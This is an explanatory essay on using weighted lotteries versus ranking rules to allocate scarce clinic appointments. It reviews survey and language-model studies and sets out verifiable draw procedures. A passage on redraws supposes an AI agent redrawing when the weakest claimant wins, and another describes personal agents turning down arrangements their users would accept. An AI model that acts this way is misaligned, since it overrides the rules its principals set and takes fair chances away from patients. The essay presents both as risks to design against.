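In *Lottery or Triage?*, Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,380 adults in 14 countries between November 2020 and May 2021. Everyone read about a clinic with 1,000 nurses and 500 doses of Covid-19 vaccine, but each person saw only one way of allocating the doses. In one version, the clinic put all the names in a container and drew 500. In the other, independent doctors read the nurses' medical histories and chose the 500 who would benefit most. People then rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the method was appropriate. The average rating was 37 for the lottery and 61 for the doctors' choice.

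The committee scored higher than the lottery in every country, but scores differed a lot between countries. The lottery averaged 21 in Chile and 62 in India, so Indians rated the lottery higher than Chileans rated the committee, which averaged 51 there. Men, people with higher incomes, people with less education and people on the political right viewed the lottery more favourably than others did.

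These ratings are evidence against an equal lottery that ignores differences between claimants. They provide little evidence about a weighted lottery, because Thomas and colleagues didn't offer one. They didn't offer a mixed rule either, such as vaccinating the most vulnerable nurses first and drawing lots among the rest. The committee's members also had no connection with the clinic and had everyone's medical history, which are advantages a real clinic may lack.

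The survey built on earlier experiments with Dutch students, who had to choose between two dying patients when there was only one hospital bed. Only 36 per cent thought it fair to decide by flipping a coin. Most judged the two patients equally deserving, but only 17 per cent flipped the coin. The others simply picked a patient, which Henning thinks a rescuer may do.

### When people toss a coin

Kappes, Zohny and colleagues (2022), in *Race and resource allocation*, found that the 2,580 American and British adults they studied were much more willing to toss a coin. About half of them had to give a ventilator to one of two patients. When both patients had the same chance of survival, 83 per cent tossed a coin. When one had a 50 per cent chance and the other 40 per cent, 72 per cent gave the ventilator to the patient with the better chance.

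Most people thus chose as if they were following a near-tie lottery with a margin of less than ten percentage points. They might have accepted a weighted lottery, but it wasn't an option. A lottery weighted by survival would have given the weaker patient a 44 per cent chance. Anyone who thought that was right had to choose between a coin toss, which raised that chance to 50 per cent, and a direct choice, which removed it.

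Fewer people chose to toss a coin when the researchers described the patients more fully. When both patients were equally likely to survive, 69 per cent of people tossed a coin if the patients differed in race, 65 per cent if they differed in sex, and 45 per cent if one was obese. In the obesity case, 41 per cent gave the ventilator to the patient of healthy weight.

People who toss a coin to choose between patients don't always see them as equal. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose between pairs of kidney patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependants. In a pilot study, 62 people could toss a coin and 60 others had to name a patient. Those who could toss a coin did so in 30 per cent of their answers.

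It seems that many people would toss a coin even though they leaned towards one patient. Without the option of a coin toss, the less popular patient's share rose only from 8 to 17 per cent. If the groups with and without that option were otherwise alike, about 71 per cent of the answers that would have been coin tosses went to the more popular patient. Those answers should have split evenly if people tossed only when they had no preference.

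McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who need a kidney and are alike except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. When people had to choose between the patients, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most tossed a coin when that was an option. This is close to Broome's case in which one claim is barely weaker than another, and most people seem to have agreed with him that such a small difference shouldn't decide the outcome.

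In a larger study, researchers compared several explanations of why each person tossed a coin. Of the 106 people who tossed at least once, 27 per cent were best described as tossing when the patients were about equal, 21 per cent as tossing when both patients seemed highly deserving, and 10 per cent as tossing when the patients were very different. For another 28 per cent, a neural network that offered no explanation fitted best. These percentages are rough because the researchers had only 20 answers from each person. The results suggest that some people toss a coin to avoid a difficult decision, and perhaps to avoid responsibility for it.

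### What popularity can show about fairness

Public opinion matters to a clinic because patients can complain, go elsewhere or press politicians to abolish the rule. But a survey can't settle whether a rule is fair. The 72 per cent who favoured the patient with the better prognosis may think, like Fumagalli, that fairness requires it, or they may think a draw would be fairer but not worth the expected loss of life, a view Broome's theory allows. Kappes and colleagues recorded people's choices without asking for their reasons, so their results fit both views.

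The average also depends on who answers. When a White patient and a patient from an ethnic minority were equally likely to survive, 24 per cent of British respondents from ethnic minorities gave the ventilator to the minority patient and 3.5 per cent to the White patient. White respondents chose each about equally often, at 13 and 14 per cent. A majority vote would hide that disagreement. All the respondents answered as the person handing out the ventilator. Someone in Cleo's position, who would never get a chance under the ranking rule, might answer differently.

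### Older models rarely took the coin

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models kidney dilemmas from McElfresh and colleagues and from other researchers. They first posted the work in 2025, and the models are now old: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3.

When the researchers offered a coin toss, the models almost never took it. Claude 3.5 Haiku took it most often, but much less often than people did. Rewording the option to say that both patients deserved the kidney, or that they were too similar to choose between, made little difference overall.

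The models' answers were also much more uniform than people's when both had to name a patient. Across 14 choices, people picked the less popular patient 17 per cent of the time. When the researchers ran each model 60 times, the figure was between 0.2 and 6 per cent.

Several models based their choice of kidney recipient almost entirely on one fact about the patients. Both DeepSeek models always favoured the younger patient, whatever the patients' drinking and health. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always favoured the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' age and health. If a 30-year-old who has five drinks a day and a 70-year-old who has one a month needed the same kidney, a hospital that switched from DeepSeek to Llama would give it to the 70-year-old instead of the 30-year-old, even if nobody there had changed their mind about age or alcohol.

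Models and people agreed on easy cases, where one patient was better placed in every respect. But in several cases that divide people, most models chose the patient most people had rejected. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient would work afterwards, and less weight to how long the patient had waited.

Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions made by 132 people. None of the four ever tossed a coin before this training. They often did afterwards, but more than 60 per cent of their tosses were in cases where the person had chosen a patient. They also chose a patient in more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had tossed a coin. This is partly because the models were given information about the two patients but not about who was deciding, so they couldn't have predicted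 answers that varied from person to person. The best model matched the person's choice among the three options 66 per cent of the time, about as often as a simple neural network trained on the same data.

The researchers treat a model's uniformity as a fault because it hides reasonable disagreement. But training it to reproduce the spread of human answers wouldn't make it fair. It would then run a lottery weighted by popularity, in which a patient whom 17 per cent of people chose would get a 17 per cent chance. Broome's weights measure what a person is owed, and a vote can give someone less than that. In the ventilator survey, the obese patient would have had about a 36 per cent chance against an equally sick patient of healthy weight, if each choice to toss a coin counts as half a vote for each patient.

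### Newer models often choose at random

A test of newer models seems at first to give the opposite result. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4. Two patients needed one kidney, and a doctor expected both to do equally well. They were alike except that one had smoked, drunk heavily or used drugs before the diagnosis and had since stopped. The models could choose either patient or decide at random, and they decided at random in 83 per cent of trials, but 68 per cent of people gave the kidney to the patient with no such history.

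In a related set of cases, the models rated patients as responsible for their own behaviour as strongly as people did, with both averaging 4.4 out of 5. But the models thought it more unfair to allocate the kidney on that basis, rating the unfairness 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people. The overall pattern of choices didn't hold for every model. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient without the habit, and GPT-5.4 mini chose the patient with the habit about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for people.

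Hosseini and colleagues think their results differ from the earlier study's because the dilemmas were different. In the newer study, the patients differed only in something the models would not act on, whereas the earlier patients differed in age, drinking and dependants. Changing "decide randomly" to "flip a coin" didn't alter the result. Newer training may also have contributed, since only Llama 3.3 appears in both studies.

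A further experiment supports their explanation. The researchers replaced the kidney with a hip operation and said that smoking raised the risk of infection and slow healing. Without extended reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 had always chosen at random between the kidney patients, but it chose the non-smoker 85 per cent of the time in the hip case. DeepSeek-V4 Pro's rate of choosing the non-smoker rose from 33 to 73 per cent. Most models changed little, so the average across all models rose only from 16 to 23 per cent.

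These newer models acted much as if they scored patients without counting desert and drew lots when the scores were close. That rule is defensible, but philosophers and the public disagree about whether desert should count in medicine. A clinic that lets the model decide takes a side, perhaps without noticing.

### Efficiency or equality

Other tests have had mixed results on whether models favour equality. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, gave 11 models 208 invented cases about rare diseases, each with two defensible options. When one option served justice, the models chose it 57 to 70 per cent of the time. This most often meant distributing equally instead of giving priority to the sickest.

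That is weaker evidence for equal chances than it sounds. None of the options was a lottery, and Zhao and colleagues define equality partly in terms of whether one patient's very expensive treatment should take a disproportionate share of the budget. A model that declines to pay for the treatment may be protecting the budget rather than trying to give everyone the same chance.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the GPT models' choices varied with who was making the decision. The odds of following the patient's own wishes were 5.7 times as high when an individual decided as when a committee did. But the researchers compared different cases rather than changing the decision-maker within one case, so some of this gap may come from other differences between the cases.

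*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion about equality. The researchers had 20 models hand out maths problems and factual questions, one at a time, to 12 smaller models of varying ability. The tasks represented opportunities to work. The researchers measured efficiency as correct answers relative to their cost, and equality on a scale from 0, where one recipient gets every task, to 1, where all get the same number. They multiplied the two for a combined score. The table compares the best and worst models with three simple rules.

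| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| GPT-5 High, the worst model | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Those with the best results so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models favour efficiency over equality. All 20 models spread the tasks less evenly than random choice did, and random choice also beat 15 of them on the combined score. But even the most efficient model was only 57 per cent as efficient as the simple efficiency rule. One reason is that some of the strongest general-purpose models relied too much on the ratings they were given at the start and too little on how the recipients performed.

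The balance also shifted easily when the prompt changed. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening models with penalties for inequality, or offering them rewards for equality, raised the average score by 0.08. The recipients were software and had no needs, so the experiment can't show how a model would weigh a sick patient's claim against total benefit.

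### Judging one's own share

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and models judge a division that affects them. The researchers asked 150 people, and models including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.6-Terra, to take the role of one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure. They gave both groups the same questions, asking either whether the pirate's share was acceptable or whether the pirate wanted to swap with someone else.

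The models matched individual people's answers between 55 and 67 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest, matched 61 per cent of answers, a lower share than the much smaller Phi-4. Models accepted a division almost every time if it was envy-free, meaning that no pirate would prefer another's share. People accepted shares that met only a weaker standard about half the time. Most models accepted them far less often, and the stronger reasoning models almost never did.

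This matters most for personal agents, because one that holds out for an envy-free offer may turn down an arrangement its user would have accepted. The models were also more self-interested than people in one respect, since most never accepted a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense.

With a single appointment, no outcome is envy-free, because the patients who miss out would rather have won. An equal lottery makes the chances envy-free, but a weighted lottery doesn't, since Cleo would exchange her two tickets for Ada's five. If models also judge chances by whether they are envy-free, they may reject weighted lotteries even when the weights reflect need. Han and colleagues didn't test this, and their definitions of fairness leave out need and merit.

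The standard that models applied depended largely on the question. When researchers asked three models whether a share was acceptable, the models usually compared it in their reasoning with an equal portion or with the other shares. When asked about a swap, they mainly considered their own gain, unless the division was already envy-free. Training two models on people's answers didn't solve the problem. One mostly learned to give the most common answer, and the other became much less accurate on the questions about swaps.

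### What a builder gets by default

A builder who asks a model which patient should get the appointment will probably get a ranking rule. If the patients differ in ways the model treats as relevant, it will tend to name the same person every time, using weights that nobody at the clinic chose. If they differ only in ways it disregards, a recent model may recommend an equal draw. None of the kidney studies offered models a weighted lottery, so it isn't clear how often they would choose one, but a builder who wants one shouldn't expect a model to suggest it without being asked.

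Variation in a model's answers isn't a substitute for a draw. If a model names Ben in 3 runs out of 100, his 3 per cent chance has no known connection to the strength of his claim. That chance could also change when the supplier updates the model.

The clinic should instead set the rule outside the model, deciding which facts count, how much each counts and whether to draw lots. The model can still read requests and pull out the relevant facts. Staff can look for hidden weights by giving the model pairs of invented patients, changing one fact at a time and noting when its choice changes. They should repeat the test with the same pairs after any change to the model, the prompt or the amount of reasoning allowed, because any of these can change who gets the appointment.

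## How an agent can run a weighted draw that others can check

Patients could distrust a lottery run by an AI agent because the draw might not be random, and even if it is, people outside the clinic may have no way to tell. A clinic can deal with both problems, but only by keeping the language model out of the draw.

### Why the model shouldn't pick the winner

Language models can describe a fair draw but can't carry one out. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told three Gemini models to inspect one of four servers at each request, choosing each server equally often. An attacker who always targets the least-guarded server would succeed 75 per cent of the time against a random guard. Over 1,024 separate requests, the models chose one server so rarely that the attacker would have succeeded between 96.6 and 99.9 per cent of the time. If the servers had been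 four patients with equal claims, one patient would have had at most a 3.4 per cent chance of being chosen, instead of 25 per cent.

The models also failed standard statistical tests when asked for random digits or decimals, and they chose some numbers, such as 7 and 42, too often. The order of the options mattered too. When asked to choose among "left", "right", "up", "down" and "fire", a model chose "up" too often, but when the researchers moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, it chose "left" and "right" too often. A patient's chance could therefore depend on where the clinic listed her. The problem persisted with larger models, longer reasoning and different settings for output variety.

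Some researchers have tried to solve this problem with better prompts. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked models to imitate coins with 101 different biases, flipping each coin 100 times. Llama 3.1 missed the intended share of heads by about 20 percentage points on average. When they instead gave it a candidate result to accept or reject, the average error fell to 6 points. A real coin would have missed by about 3 points by chance.

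Another method is to have the model write a random string and base its choice on that, but the strings aren't random either. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) found in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* that Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available characters. They have the model write two strings and compare them character by character, so that a preference for certain characters largely cancels out. This came closer to the target than a single string or a direct request in 24 of 25 tests. The researchers want models to be able to sample without outside tools, but a clinic has little reason to share that aim, because patients can't check a number the model made up, however random it is.

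Letting the model write its own code for the draw is safer but can still fail. In tests by Gu and colleagues, the environment that ran the code seemed to start from the same internal state every time, so separate draws repeated results. Telling the model to seed the draw with the current time helped, but Gemini 2.5 didn't always do so.

Strong models do much better when someone else supplies the random number. Given 0.639 and a list of seven colours, Qwen3-32B correctly divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts and named the colour whose part contained the number. The same method works for unequal chances. For the clinic's single slot, Ada's claim of 5 covers the range from 0 to 0.5, Ben's claim of 3 covers 0.5 to 0.8 and Cleo's claim of 2 covers 0.8 to 1, so 0.71 gives the slot to Ben. A few lines of code can do this reliably, so the agent should call a program that gets its random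 number from an outside source, and then report the result.

### From the eligibility rule to the appeal

The draw is one of eight steps. The agent or a program can handle most of the others, but people should decide who is eligible, what the weights are and whether an appeal succeeds.

| Step | Who decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fix eligibility | Clinicians and managers, in a published policy | Staff move the threshold after seeing who applied |
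| Set and publish the weights | The same people, with patients' representatives | The model adds weights of its own |
| Freeze the list | The agent, at a published time | A late entry changes everyone else's chances |
| Draw once | A program with an outside source of randomness | The agent draws again |
| Record the draw | The program, which sends a copy to an auditor | The clinic can't show how it reached the result |
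| Notify patients | The agent, with staff phoning people who don't reply | A winner misses the message |
| Fill declined places | The program, from an order it has already drawn | Someone uses a new draw to help a friend |
| Hear appeals | A person who took no part in the draw | Unhappy losers use appeals to get a second draw |

Before the list closes, the agent should tell each patient how many tickets she has and why, so that patients can correct mistakes before anyone has won or lost. If a mistake is found after the draw, the clinic can make up the missing chance without taking the slot from the winner. Suppose Cleo lost with 2 of 10 tickets but should have had 5 of 13. Giving her a separate 3-in-13 chance at the next slot brings her overall chance to 0.2 + 0.8 × 3/13 = 5/13.

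If an agent may redraw, claimants may not get the chances that their weights assign them. If a member of staff could secretly run the draw up to ten times, there would be an 89 per cent chance that Cleo won at least once. An agent might also redraw in good faith, because it thinks a program has failed or because a win for the weakest claimant looks like an error. If it redrew half the times that Cleo won, her chance would fall from 20 to 11 per cent. The program should therefore accept only one draw for each frozen list and log every attempt.

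A refusal doesn't require a new draw either, because the program can keep drawing after it picks the winner until it has ranked everyone. A clinic should expect to need reserves, since most winners of the antibody lottery at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center never received the medicine. If Ben comes first and declines, Ada has a 5/7 chance of being next. Her total chance is 0.5 + 0.3 × 5/7, or 5/7, the same as if Ben had never entered.

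### Two slots and exact chances

When the clinic fills two slots by drawing one winner after another, the patients' chances (0.84, 0.675 and 0.486) are closer together than their claims. *On the inclusion probabilities in some unequal probability sampling plans without replacement* (Yu, 2010) proves that this always happens to some degree, and that the chances become more even as the number of winners grows. The default function for weighted sampling in R, a widely used statistics language, draws this way, so a programmer who uses it could weaken the clinic's weights without noticing.

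To make the chances exactly proportional, the clinic multiplies each person's share of the tickets by the number of slots. This gives Ada a chance of 1, Ben 0.6 and Cleo 0.4. The clinic then holds a single draw that selects either Ada and Ben, with probability 0.6, or Ada and Cleo, with probability 0.4. If it held a separate draw for each person, Ben and Cleo might both win or both lose. If the claims are months of health, the single draw yields 7.6 months on average, compared with about 7.2 for drawing one person after another and 8 for ranking.

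The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem shows that such a draw always exists, even when the slots differ, as when one is in the morning, the other is in the afternoon, and each patient should have an equal chance of either.

| | Morning | Afternoon | No slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Cleo | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Every row and every column adds up to 1. *Revisiting EFX and fPO Allocations for Binary Chores* (2026) states the theorem that a computer can quickly split any such table with *n* rows into a lottery over at most *n*² complete assignments. The computer first picks an assignment whose entries in the table are all above zero, such as Ada in the morning, Ben in the afternoon and Cleo without a slot. The smallest of these three entries is 0.3, so this assignment gets a probability of 0.3. The computer subtracts 0.3 from each of the three entries and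 repeats these steps until every entry in the table is zero. In this example, the process produces four assignments, and Ada has a slot in all of them. Ben gets the other slot in two, with a probability of 0.3 each, and Cleo gets it in the other two, with 0.2 each.

There is usually more than one way to split the table, as *Decomposition Envy-Freeness in Random Assignment* (2026) points out, and the choice can matter. Suppose four patients, two of them from a poor district, have equal claims to two slots. Tossing a coin between the district's pair and the other pair gives each patient a one-half chance of a slot, but half the time the district gets nothing. Drawing one of the six possible pairs at random gives each patient the same chance, and the district gets nothing only one time in six.

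When the slots are identical, the agent can use a simpler method that avoids listing every outcome. *Large Deviations Inequalities for Unequal Probability Sampling Without Replacement* (Foster and Hart, 2024) describes a series of contests between two people, in which the winner takes as much of the loser's chance as possible. Suppose a fourth patient, Mia, joins with a claim of 2. The chances of getting one of the two slots are now 5/6 for Ada, 1/2 for Ben and 1/3 each for Cleo and Mia. Ada and Ben hold 4/3 between them, so one of them gets a slot and the other keeps a chance of 1/3. Ada wins this contest with probability 3/4, which keeps both their overall chances unchanged. The loser then tosses a coin with Cleo, and the winner takes the other's chance and holds 2/3. That person beats Mia for the last slot with probability 2/3.

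This method also limits bad luck for groups. With 100 places, a group that holds a fifth of the tickets will get more than a third of the places at most about 2 per cent of the time.

A proportional chance can exceed 1. If Ada, Ben and Cleo have claims of 7, 2 and 1 and there are two slots, Ada's chance would be 1.4. The standard remedy, described in CRAN's *Take-all units*, a guide to an R package, is to give Ada a slot for certain and share the rest among the others in proportion to their claims. Ben then has a 2/3 chance of the second slot and Cleo has 1/3. If this step pushes someone else's chance above 1, the program repeats it. As slots become more plentiful, the weighted lottery therefore starts to act like a ranking rule for the strongest claimants.

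### A draw that outsiders can repeat

Publishing the program's code isn't enough to prove that the right person won. An LSE blog post explains that lottery software often takes its randomness from the state of the computer, such as the time of day or hard drive activity. Nobody can recreate that state later, so nobody can reproduce the result.

An agent can calculate the whole draw from one number, called a seed. The same list, program and seed always give the same winner, so anyone can repeat the calculation to check it, and running it twice does no harm. The clinic must not be able to pick the seed, because it could try thousands until its favourite won. The blog Educated Guesswork recommends publishing the list in a fixed order, the program and the source of the seed before the seed exists, and choosing a source that no likely cheat could control. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which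 sets technical standards for the internet, has used lottery results and the last digits of stock prices to select volunteers for a committee.

A clinic could close its list at noon and use that evening's national lottery numbers for its draw. It could also add a secret number of its own, in case someone rigged the national lottery. Before the lottery, the clinic publishes a commitment, which is a short code calculated from the secret number. The code doesn't reveal the number, and in practice no other number would match it. After the lottery, the clinic reveals its number, and anyone can check it against the code to confirm that the clinic didn't change it. An auditor should hold a copy of the number, because a clinic that disliked the result might claim to have lost it.

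Thomson (2023) describes a similar procedure step by step in *Verifiable Random Selection*. The program combines the seed with each entry's label to get a number that looks random, then sorts the entries by these numbers and selects the lowest. A clinic can turn this into a weighted draw by giving every ticket its own label, so that Ada has five labels and Cleo two. The reserve list then follows the order in which patients' first tickets appear.

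A public list of names would reveal who was ill, so the clinic should publish codes instead and tell each patient only her own. If even a patient's number of tickets might identify her, the clinic can publish a cryptographic commitment to the list and show the list only to the auditor. The auditor also has to compare the list with patient records. Otherwise the clinic could enter invented patients and give their slots to friends, and the calculation would still look correct.

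Some people will trust numbered balls more than any calculation. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia studied how to choose members of citizens' assemblies, which must include set numbers of people from different groups, in *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*. Organizers can publish 1,000 possible panels, numbered 000 to 999, and draw three digits in public. Anyone can work out their chance by counting the panels that include them. Using only 1,000 panels means rounding the chances, but Flanigan and colleagues prove that the rounding need not change anyone's chance by more than the size of the panel divided by 1,000. The clinic can fill its two slots by drawing one ball from ten numbered 0 to 9. Ada and Ben get the slots if the number is 0 to 5, and Ada and Cleo get them if it is 6 to 9.

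### A visa lottery that became a queue

Every year the American diversity visa lottery selects 100,000 people, who can then apply for 50,000 visas. The 2012 lottery received almost 15 million applications. According to the federal appeals court judgment in *Smirnov v. Clinton* (D.C. Circuit, 2012), a new computer program that should have shuffled the applications took them almost exactly in order of arrival, so 98 per cent of the winning applications came from the first two days of a 30-day entry period. About 22,000 winners had already looked up their results when the State Department closed the website. The department annulled the draw and held another, in which most of the people who later appealed were not selected.

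The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) blames poor testing. The department had stopped using a commercial program that had worked for years. The contractor that wrote the replacement checked that it selected the right number of people in total and applied the right limit to each region, but did not check that the selection was random. The department's independent testing team took no part in the testing.

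A clinic could catch an error like this by running 10,000 trial draws on an invented list. With claims of 5, 3 and 2, Ada should win about 5,000 of them. A total that differs from 5,000 by more than about 150 would suggest a fault. Staff should also compare the winners' entry times with everyone else's before announcing a real result.

The winners of the first draw sued to keep their places. The judges said that the first draw was unlawful because the regulations required a random order, and that restoring its winners would be at least as unfair to the winners of the second. Le Blevennec's argument that winning a draw gives someone a claim doesn't help these first winners much, because most of them had won by applying early. The case suggests that a clinic should draw again only if an outsider could prove the fault without knowing who won, and that someone other than the agent should decide.

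### The numbers New York didn't want to show

New York's school lottery gives each child one random number. Marian (2023), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability through Crowdsourcing*, describes how parents got to see their children's numbers. The city's education department first refused to share them, saying that families wouldn't understand the long strings of numbers and letters. Parents then filed requests under the state's freedom of information law, and the department released the numbers.

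Marian, a computer scientist, worked out how to read the numbers. They are written with 16 symbols, 0 to 9 and then a to f, and lower numbers win. The first two symbols show where a child stands. For example, a number starting with 6b is about 42 per cent of the way down the list. Marian also asked parents to report their children's numbers and results, and used them to estimate each school's cut-off, which the department had refused to release.

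Secrecy made parents suspicious. Some concluded that the lottery was rigged because several children they knew had bad numbers, although this often happens by chance in small groups. A clinic with a few patients in each draw will face the same suspicion. It could publish yearly totals showing how often patients with each number of tickets won and how often they were expected to win.

New York now shows families their lottery numbers before they choose schools. *Making school choice lotteries transparent* (2025) finds benefits in theory and in laboratory experiments. A family that may list only 12 schools can avoid wasting choices on schools it has little chance of getting. But in 2022 some parents found that they could get a new number by cancelling an application and starting again. A family that did this ten times could expect its best number to be in about the top 9 per cent. A system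 that reveals numbers early should tie each number to the child instead of the application.

### When the same people enter again

A patient who loses and still needs an appointment will enter the next draw. How many tickets she should have depends on whether her first chance partly satisfied her claim to the good. Vong thinks losing a fair draw leaves the claim intact, so she should have the same number as before. If the chance did partly satisfy her claim, as Broome suggests, she should have fewer than a newcomer with the same need. Lazenby's example of a patient who has never had a chance implies this too. Yet many people would want to give more tickets to someone who has lost five times.

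The best reason to give Cleo more tickets after she loses is that waiting does harm. Her claim may have grown after five more weeks in pain, and a clinician can reassess it. Adding tickets after every loss is a crude substitute for reassessment, but it makes long runs of losses less likely. Suppose Cleo starts with 2 tickets and competes each week against two new patients whose claims give them 4 each. Her chance of losing five weeks in a row is 33 per cent if she stays at 2 tickets, and 7 per cent if she gets 2 more after each loss. But by the fifth week she would have 10 tickets to each newcomer's 4, even though their need on arrival is twice what hers was. Capping her at 4 tickets would keep her from overtaking them and put the risk of five straight losses at 16 per cent.

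Losers should at least get a fresh draw. New York told families that each child would get a new random number for every school's waiting list, but in 2022 it reused the original numbers at some schools. Children with bad numbers lost again, while those with good numbers, many of whom already had good places, got several more offers. Marian thinks reversing the numbers would have been fairest, so that the unluckiest children came first. An agent can still use one drawn order to replace a patient who declines the clinic's slot, because the reserves are still competing for the same appointment and none of them has received anything.

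### Explaining a result that chance decided

Some laws give people a right to know how an automated decision was made. In New York, parents are entitled to see any information used to decide their child's admission to a public school. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision that a computer makes alone, if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Being refused a specialist appointment may well have such an effect.

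The draw is easier to explain than the weights. The agent can tell Cleo that she had 2 of the 10 tickets and that the seed produced 0.71, a number assigned to Ben. There is no further reason why Ben won. The clinic also has to explain why Cleo had only two tickets, which is much harder if a complicated model set the weights than if the clinic used a short published list of criteria.

The clinic should store these explanations when it holds the draw. New York's education department rejected a request for every school's cut-off partly because the freedom of information law didn't require it to do the extensive programming needed to answer. An agent can avoid that problem by saving the frozen list, the weights, the program, the seed and the result together, so that an auditor can repeat the draw years later.
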